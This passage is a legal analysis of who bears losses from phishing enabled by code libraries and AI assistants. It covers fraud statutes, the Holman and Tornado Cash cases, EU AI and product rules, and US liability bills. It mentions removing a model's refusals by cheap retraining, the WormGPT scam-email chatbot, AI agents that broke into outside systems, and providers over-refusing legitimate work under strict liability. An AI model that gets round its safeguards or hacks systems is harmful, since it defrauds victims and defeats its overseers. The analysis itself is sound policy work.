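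The directive's list of payment crimes fits Ben's case better than Ana's. It includes stealing payment details, and a recital mentions phishing and imitation websites. It also includes causing a transfer by interfering with a computer system or its data. A page that only frightened Ana into sending her own money doesn't clearly fit either description. National fraud laws may still cover a tool for making such pages, since the directive sets only minimum rules.

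The American access-device statute, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes people who make, sell or possess "device-making equipment". An access device can be a card, an account number, a PIN or another means of getting into an account. To be guilty, an open-source author must act with intent to defraud. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Device-Making Equipment—Illegal Possession or Production*, defines this as an intent to deprive a victim of money or property by deception.

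This statute fits a machine for printing fake cards better than a phishing kit, because a kit collects real card numbers rather than making new ones. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to charge a kit's author with conspiracy or with aiding wire fraud. The definition also covers equipment "primarily used" for making access devices, whatever its designer intended. If criminals became the main users of a legitimate tool, its author would have to rely on having had no intent to defraud.

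| Offence | What kind of tool | What the author must know or intend | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 7 | One designed or adapted for fraud, or any tool if the author intends fraud | The tool's fraudulent design, or an intention that people use it for fraud | 10 years |
| EU, Article 7 | One primarily designed or specifically adapted for listed payment crimes | An intention that people use it for those crimes, unless national law requires less | Set by each country, but at least 2 years |
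| US, access-device statute | One designed or primarily used for making access devices | Intent to defraud | 15 years for a first offence |

### The student who sold phishing kits

On 23 July 2025 a London court sentenced Ollie Holman, a 21-year-old student, to seven years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025) says he made and supplied 1,052 kits imitating 69 organisations in 24 countries. Each contained a fake web page with scripts that collected whatever victims typed. Prosecutors estimate the losses at £100 million or more, or at least £95,000 per kit.

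Holman distributed the kits on the messaging service Telegram and gave buyers advice and technical support. Police arrested him in October 2023 and seized his devices, but he went on supporting the kits until they arrested him again in May 2024. After the first arrest, he would have struggled to claim that he didn't know what his customers were doing.

He pleaded guilty to seven charges, including two under section 7, so no court had to decide what separates an illegal kit from a dual-use tool. His kits were clearly illegal. He would still have been guilty under section 7 if he had given them away under an open-source licence, because the offence doesn't require a sale. Zak Coyne, who ran a subscription phishing service called LabHost, was jailed for eight and a half years in April 2025, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed* (2025).

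The card-checking library's author could end up in a similar position by helping someone commit fraud. Suppose the novice asks on the project's forum how to send each victim's card number to a Telegram account before the victim gets suspicious. If the author replies with working code, the library is still lawful, but the author has written that code for a fraud.

### Tools that test people by tricking them

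A tool like Gophish is a harder case because it exists to send deceptive emails and collect the responses, but it still isn't designed for fraud as the Fraud Act defines it. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. A company that tests its own staff intends no such gain or loss. The author's position would be different if the tool had features that only a thief needs, such as sorting stolen cards by credit limit.

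Holman also admitted encouraging or assisting offences while believing that one or more would be committed. That charge should worry developers of testing tools more than section 7 does, because someone can believe an offence will be committed without wanting it to happen. Cisco researchers reported in October 2024 that criminals had used Gophish to spread malicious software, and the developer of any popular testing tool probably expects a few users to be criminals. English law also makes it an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used for hacking.

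The encouraging-or-assisting offence has a defence for people who acted reasonably. An author could point to the tool's honest users and its value for training staff, and I think most juries would accept that, but depending on a jury's view of what is reasonable is still uncomfortable. EU law gives testers more certainty. The article *Tools used for committing offences*, in a separate directive on hacking, covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for attacks, and only when people supply them "without right" and intend someone to use them in an attack. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court read the country's own hacking-tool offence similarly and said that a program's mere suitability for crime isn't enough.

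### Tornado Cash

The prosecution of Roman Storm is the hardest test so far of whether publishing code can make someone guilty of a crime. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Many people deposit equal amounts into a shared pool, and each later withdraws to a new address by proving mathematically that they made a deposit. The pools are programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 the founders gave up the power to change them, so nobody can switch them off. But the founders maintained a website that made the pools easy to use.

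Prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions, and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and couldn't agree on the other two charges, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). The Record's *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge* reports that the conviction carries at most five years in prison.

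Mayer Brown sensibly advises developers and operators of such services to find out whether they need a licence. But a licence wouldn't have saved Storm, because it is no defence to knowingly helping to move criminals' money. Prosecutors argued at trial that he had done this, after dropping the part of the charge about failing to register the business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* puts the amount at more than $1 billion.

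In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges. As of spring 2026 the judge hadn't ruled on Storm's request or sentenced him.

Running a service differs from publishing code because the operator keeps making choices. Storm could have added checks to the website, or closed it, after learning that thieves were using it. The card-checking library's author has no such control over the novice's page, because the novice has a copy that works without the author. Storm's lawyers could argue that the pools would also have kept working without him, and he never held users' money. The prosecution answered that he and his partners ran the whole operation as a business. The jury didn't have to give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show how much the website mattered or whether the code alone would have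 been enough.

Other courts have reached different conclusions. In November 2024 an American appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on the unchangeable pools, because nobody owns or controls them. Six months earlier, a Dutch court had sentenced another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, holding him responsible for what the software did even though it ran automatically. Pertsev appealed. The American conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog, was upheld on appeal in September 2026. It is less useful here because Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes a dispute about where the trial took place and how reliable the forensic evidence was.

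Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, tried to reassure programmers. Just Security quotes him as saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that contributing to an open-source project isn't one either unless the programmer specifically intends to help criminals. That standard would easily protect both library authors. But it comes only from a speech, and the department later asked to try Storm again.

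### What a licence disclaimer can do

Most open-source licences disclaim liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides the software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability for any claim or damages. The novice accepts these terms by using the library, and so does a company that builds it into a product. Ana hasn't accepted them, so the disclaimer doesn't bind her, and neither do an AI provider's terms of use.

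Ana has no good claim against the library authors, even without a disclaimer. They didn't know about the fraud, owed her no duty under ordinary negligence law, and wrote code that worked. A disclaimer is more useful when a business loses money because of a bug and blames the author, but the law limits what it can exclude. German law doesn't let people exclude liability in advance for harm they cause intentionally. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and can exclude liability for other negligent losses only if the term is reasonable.

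Authors can also be careless about who controls their code. In September 2025 attackers used a phishing email to trick Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular JavaScript libraries, into giving up his login, then published versions of the libraries that could divert cryptocurrency payments to themselves. If the same thing happened to the card-checking library, attackers could steal Ben's details from an honest shop's website. He could argue that the author should have protected the account better, but he would face the usual problem of pure economic loss, and the author would also be a victim of fraud.

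### When a company builds the library into a product

The EU's new product liability directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who posts the card-checking library on a public site. It would cover the author if they charged for the library, or if they supplied it in exchange for users' personal data and used that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

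A company that builds the free library into something it sells becomes responsible for the library's defects. Suppose the site builder's paid photo gallery includes a free library, and a bug in that library destroys Ben's family pictures. He can claim from the builder but not from the volunteer. The builder can't use the MIT disclaimer against him, because the directive doesn't allow a contract to limit a victim's rights. Ana can't recover her 10,000 this way, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

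Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* asks who should pay when a business builds an AI agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. The directive gives a clear answer only for some victims. If a defect caused the agent to wipe a consumer's private files, the business that sold it would be responsible even if the defect came from the open model. The company in Axios's example would have to claim under other law, because only people can claim under the directive.

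Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, requires manufacturers to check open-source components carefully before using them in a product and to report any vulnerability they find to whoever maintains the component. Volunteers who contribute code have no duties under the Act.

Lawmakers created a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward is typically a foundation that looks after a widely used library. Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report security problems. The authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but can't fine it. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

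If such a foundation supported the layout library, it would have to deal properly with a flaw that let hackers into websites. It wouldn't have to stop the novice from using a sound copy on a phishing page, because the Act is about software that attackers can break into.

### The AI Act's exemptions

The two libraries aren't AI, so their authors don't need the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The Act has one exemption for AI systems and another for general-purpose models.

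The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, use a banned technique or fall under the transparency rules. If someone published an open-source chatbot built to pose as a bank and trick people into handing over their savings, the ban on manipulative AI would still apply.

The exemption for general-purpose models removes only the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and let people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask for permission, so some models that their makers call open don't qualify. Models that the developer charges for don't qualify either. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, which include the most capable open-weight models.

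The guidelines leave a gap that could matter for phishing. A person who modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who removes the safeguards therefore has no duties as a model provider. The original developer, having already released the model, can't repair the altered copy.

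### What an open-weight developer can still do

After releasing a model, the developer can't take back copies or control how people use them. It can stop offering the model for download, publish a safer version, and ask public repositories to remove versions that others have altered for fraud. None of this would affect a novice who already has the model on a laptop and has no reason to replace it with one that refuses to help with fraud.

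This loss of control helps the developer against claims that depend on knowledge. The developer helped the novice on the day the novice downloaded the model, so a bank's complaint a month later comes too late to make the developer an accomplice. The complaint still matters for later downloads from the developer's own page, because each is a new act of supply. But the developer learns very little from a complaint about one novice about the next person who downloads the model.

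The same loss of control can hurt the developer in a negligence case. The developer knew before release that it could not correct a mistake afterwards, so it had good reason to test more carefully than the provider of a hosted assistant would. If it also knew that an hour's retraining could remove the model's refusals, those refusals are poor evidence of care. Ana would still have to overcome the problem of pure economic loss and the fact that the novice could have found another open model.

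Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied liability for child abuse images under German law, using a downloadable model as their standard case. They concluded that an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative could personally be an accessory to a user's crime, but that employees who only worked on the model generally wouldn't be. The general rules they applied also cover fraud. German law punishes negligence only where a statute says so, and aiding a fraud has to be intentional. A developer who carelessly publishes a model that turns out to be good at phishing therefore isn't guilty of aiding fraud, though one who accepted the risk might be.

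Someone who adapts a model for criminals faces much greater legal risk than someone who publishes a general-purpose one. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails that its seller advertised on a criminal forum. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. Under English law, the seller's conduct would closely fit section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, because he adapted a program for fraud and offered it to fraudsters. EleutherAI had only published a model that people could use for almost any kind of writing.

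Many companies that publish open-weight models also host assistants built on them. If the novice used the company's own website, the company would be in the same position as any other AI provider. If the site builder ran the open model on its own servers, Ana would do better to pursue the builder, which controls both the model and the page.

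## How should the loss be divided?

In the United States and most of the EU, Ana will probably bear her own loss of 10,000. Lawmakers could make someone else pay, but the best payer if they want to compensate victims may be the wrong one if they want to prevent fraud.

Ana is most likely to get her money back from a company that is solvent and easy to find, such as her bank. Making someone pay prevents fraud only if they can do something about it and would rather act than pay again. A government fund could refund Ana in full without stopping any phishing, while a heavy fine on an AI provider might stop some phishing without refunding her. One way to do both is to make the bank refund her first and then let it recover the money from whoever could have prevented the loss.

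### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of each precaution with the losses it would otherwise pay for. It won't and shouldn't prevent every loss, because some precautions cost more than the losses they avoid.

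A company can take precautions that protect thousands of people at once. Ana might have prevented her own loss with less effort by calling her bank, but the risk of losing her savings already gave her a strong reason to be careful, and the page deceived her anyway.

Suppose 1,000 novices a year each get a phishing page from a hosted AI assistant, and each page costs its victims $10,000, or $10 million in total. Banks, site hosts and AI providers could each take one precaution. The figures below are invented, and the cost of each precaution includes the inconvenience to honest customers.

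| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Phone customers before unusual payments | $1.5 million | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Hosts | Compare new pages with real banks' pages | $0.4 million | $3 million | $2.6 million |
| AI providers | Review suspicious requests | $0.8 million | $6 million | $5.2 million |

If only one of them could act, it should be the AI providers. But the table assumes that a novice gives up after a refusal. Some would switch to an open-weight model, where nobody reviews the requests. If *s* is the share who switch and succeed, the AI providers' net saving in millions of dollars is:

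6 × (1 − *s*) − 0.8

If 43% switch, the net saving falls to about $2.6 million, no more than the hosts' check saves. If about 87% switch, the net saving is zero. If 90% switch, AI providers spend $800,000 to prevent $600,000 of fraud.

The other two precautions still work, because the page needs a host and the money has to leave Ana's account whichever model wrote the code. Fraudsters can also move to a host that ignores complaints, so the payment is probably the hardest step for them to avoid.

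Nobody knows the real value of *s*. A beginner may find it difficult to install a model today, but this will get easier as the software improves, and building a login page doesn't require a very capable model. The case for making AI providers pay for losses caused by unknown phishers is therefore likely to weaken over time.

The case is much stronger when a provider already knows about a particular phisher. Closing a reported account might cost $20 in staff time. If the phisher would otherwise cause $10,000 in losses and has a 90% chance of carrying on elsewhere, closing the account still prevents an expected loss of $1,000.

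### Should only the fraudster pay?

OpenAI takes roughly this position in its dispute with Nippon Life. The best argument for it is that the novice alone decided to steal. If a toolmaker has to pay for that decision, it is hard to explain why the laptop maker and the phone company don't.

Some lawmakers also want to focus on the fraudster. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Lisa Blunt Rochester and Tim Sheehy, would make it an offence to use AI or other technology to impersonate a real or fictitious person for money, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*. The sponsors are targeting cloned voices and deepfake videos, and it is less clear whether a copied bank page would count as impersonating a "person". But the novice is already guilty of fraud, so a new offence would do little for Ana.

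If only the fraudster is liable, the victim or the bank bears the loss when the fraudster disappears, as usually happens. Such a rule also does little to discourage people who don't expect to get caught. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told senators that existing law will "under-deter" malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

### Negligence or strict liability?

The Trump administration says it wants to use existing laws to make AI developers pay for harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue these laws would work better than new rules. Under them, a provider would usually pay only if it was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they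 see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

An advantage of negligence is that a court can weigh the burden on honest users. But existing negligence law usually excludes Ana's kind of loss, so the administration's approach would leave her roughly where she is. She might not even realise she has a claim. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government technology agency NTIA, points out that people harmed by AI often have trouble proving, or even recognising, that an AI system was involved. The AI Frontiers commentary *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges and state legislators lack the tools to deal with AI risks consistently.

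A duty to look for phishers also takes some privacy away from users. With the classifier described earlier, staff would read the requests of more than 100 honest users for every phisher they found. Courts could reduce this intrusion by accepting automated checks on what the code does.

Strict liability would spare Ana from proving carelessness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made an influential case for it in 2024. Courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether a company left out a known precaution, and seldom whether it should have done more safety research or released the product at all. A company that must pay for the harm regardless of its precautions has to consider those questions itself. But Weil was mainly concerned with catastrophes, and his argument is weaker for phishing, where the harm is familiar and fraudsters have other tools.

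Not everyone who favours strict liability would extend it to stolen money. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he recommended it for serious physical injury or death connected with a cyber incident, so Ana would still recover nothing under his proposal.

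The main danger of strict liability is that providers would refuse too many legitimate requests. Suppose a stricter filter prevented $500,000 of fraud but cost honest users $2 million in lost work. A strictly liable provider might install it anyway, since it would avoid paying for the $500,000 of fraud and lose only the subscriptions of users who left. A court applying negligence law wouldn't require that filter.

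Small developers would be more exposed than large ones. A company with millions of subscribers can spread the cost of a phishing campaign among them, while a start-up with one popular coding tool could go bankrupt. Strict liability could also make banks less careful. If AI providers had to reimburse banks for every refund, the banks in the example would save no money by spending $1.5 million a year on phone calls.

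### Splitting the loss

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She thinks companies that host and deploy models may also deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a similar model bill, under which developers, distributors and deployers could be "jointly and severally liable", with each company's share based on its actual contribution. The bill would also void contracts that push a leading developer's liability onto its business customers, which would protect a small site builder that had no power to negotiate.

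Joint and several liability normally means that the victim can collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer, who must then seek the others' shares from them. Suppose a court holds the novice 70% responsible for Ana's loss, the site host 20% and the AI provider 10%. Ana could collect all 10,000 from the provider. If each party owed only its own share, she would get 3,000 from the two companies and would probably not recover the novice's 7,000.

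The AI provider would object that it is paying 10,000 for a 10% share because it is rich and the novice has vanished. Working out the shares could also easily cost more than 10,000 if each company hired an expert. Fixed shares, like the equal split between British banks, avoid that expense and can give each company a reason to act if they are large enough.

Suppose nearly all the refused novices in the example switch to open-weight models, so that only hosts and banks can prevent much of the loss. The hosts' check prevents $3 million of the $10 million in losses. If the banks' calls still stop 40% of the remaining $7 million, they prevent another $2.8 million. Together the two precautions save $3.9 million after costs, more than either saves alone.

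The banks spend $1.5 million to prevent that $2.8 million, so calling saves them money only if they bear more than 54% of the losses. If the banks are already calling, the hosts' check prevents $1.8 million at a cost of $400,000, so hosts need to bear more than 22%. Both have a reason to act if banks bear 60% and hosts bear 40%. Under an equal split, the banks would spend $1.5 million to save themselves $1.4 million, and they might stop calling. A regulator would have to set the shares without knowing these numbers precisely and adjust the shares as fraud changed.

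### Insurance and compensation funds

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to cover damage that no insurance paid for. Several countries already insure driving this way. British motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Phishing victims are in a somewhat similar position when the phisher disappears.

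A fund could pay Ana without anyone having to decide who was careless. In the invented example, it could cover the whole $10 million by charging 5 million AI subscribers $2 a year each. But if the fund covered only fraud that used an AI assistant, Ana would have to prove that an assistant wrote the page, which victims usually can't do. If it covered all phishing, AI subscribers could fairly object to paying for losses from pages that people wrote by hand. A broader levy on banks, hosts, telecoms companies and AI providers would address that objection.

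Compulsory insurance wouldn't help Ana unless the law first made the provider responsible for her loss, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable. It could still influence how providers behave, because an insurer can charge a careless company more. To set those prices, insurers would need to know which assistants write the most phishing pages, and they don't have good data on that. Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies.

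A fund could also weaken banks' incentive to prevent fraud. If it reimbursed banks in full for every refund, the banks in the example could save $1.5 million by ending their phone calls, and fraud losses could rise by as much as $4 million. The fund could avoid this by leaving banks to bear a substantial part of each refund, or by charging a higher levy to banks with more fraud. It would then work much like shared liability, but would need an extra agency to run it.

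### Would the AI LEAD Act reach Ana's loss?

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more for Ana than current American product liability law. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, supports the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. In his office's press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill itself, U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), goes well beyond physical injury by defining harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so Ana's 10,000 would count.

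She would have two main ways to win:

1. She could prove that the provider was careless in designing the assistant. She would normally have to describe a reasonable safer design.
2. She could prove that the assistant was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The provider would then be liable even if it had taken every possible care.

The second rule expressly covers foreseeable misuse and doesn't limit it to lawful behaviour, so it fits phishing better than the EU directive does. Ana also wouldn't need to have bought anything from the provider. But she would still have to prove a defect and causation, and the provider could also try a Section 230 defence, since the bill doesn't mention that section.

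A bank may not be able to sue under the bill. The definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Ben's bank could therefore refund his 2,000 and have no claim under the bill. This looks like a drafting mistake, since one of the bill's headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The omission matters because banks are the most likely to sue over fraud they have refunded.

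The bill's rules for "deployers", the people and companies that use or operate an AI system, don't always put the loss on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a web host offers its customers another company's AI tool without changing it. If the tool's developer is before the court and can pay, the host can usually leave the case, even though the host could see the finished page. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the host can be liable instead. When the novice runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the novice is the deployer, and Ana is left to pursue the fraudster.

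When both the developer and the deployer contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, not a portion. A court would have to decide whether Ana could collect her whole loss from the provider.

The bill has no exemption for small or open-source developers, so a hobbyist who retrained a model could face the same strict liability as Google. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is probably most convincing for hobbyists and small firms, because large companies can afford lawyers and better filters.

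### The other proposals

| Proposal | Latest reported status | Would it reach Ana's 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Yes, if she proves fault or a defect, and causation |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in autumn 2026 | No, unless an AI agent hacked something |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Perhaps, if an AI agent caused the loss |
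| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September 2026 | No |
| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | Perhaps |
| Florida proposal | Announced in September 2026 | Perhaps, through payments to victims |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it would have to go through the legislative process again from the start.

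Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators had introduced the bill by 1 October, while LaCasse, writing a day later, describes it as planned. The bill responds to a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Under that law, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that no one at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone. But Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer he interviewed, says that after several such incidents a company can hardly say it didn't know what its agents could do.

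葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. That is close to negligence, although Roll Call reports that Hawley described the standard as reckless design. Neither version helps Ana, because nobody hacked her account. Either might help someone like Ben if an AI agent used a stolen password to get into his online bank account, but not if a person did.

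Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on 7 October according to Targeted News Service, is also about agents. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Ana is certainly a third party, but the novice's assistant only wrote a page, whereas an agent might also have published it, sent the texts and answered her questions. Her claim would be stronger if an agent had done those things, provided the law counted lost money as harm.

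The Senate talks concern much larger dangers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has mentioned biological and nuclear threats. A phishing page is not a catastrophic risk, so the new duty wouldn't protect Ana.

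The same talks could still affect her, because the draft would override state AI laws. If it replaced only state laws written specifically for AI, Florida's proposal might be at risk, but her ordinary negligence claim would survive. If it also replaced state negligence claims, she would lose one of her few options and gain nothing. A more carefully limited House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years but preserve common-law claims, including product liability, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In July its sponsors introduced only the part on audits and transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

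Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, might help Ana more. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Phishing is foreseeable, so the main question would again be whether harm includes lost money. The draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections than its own.

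Florida's proposal would make companies pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside monitoring if their chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. If the state obtained the payments to victims itself, Ana wouldn't need to pay for a lawsuit over 10,000. But lawmakers would have to specify whether a chatbot that writes an ordinary-looking login page is taking part in a crime. Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027.

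At least one bill would protect developers instead. The RISE Act, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give some developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. The immunity wouldn't cover other uses. The novice isn't providing a professional service to Ana, so the provider couldn't use the Act against her claim.
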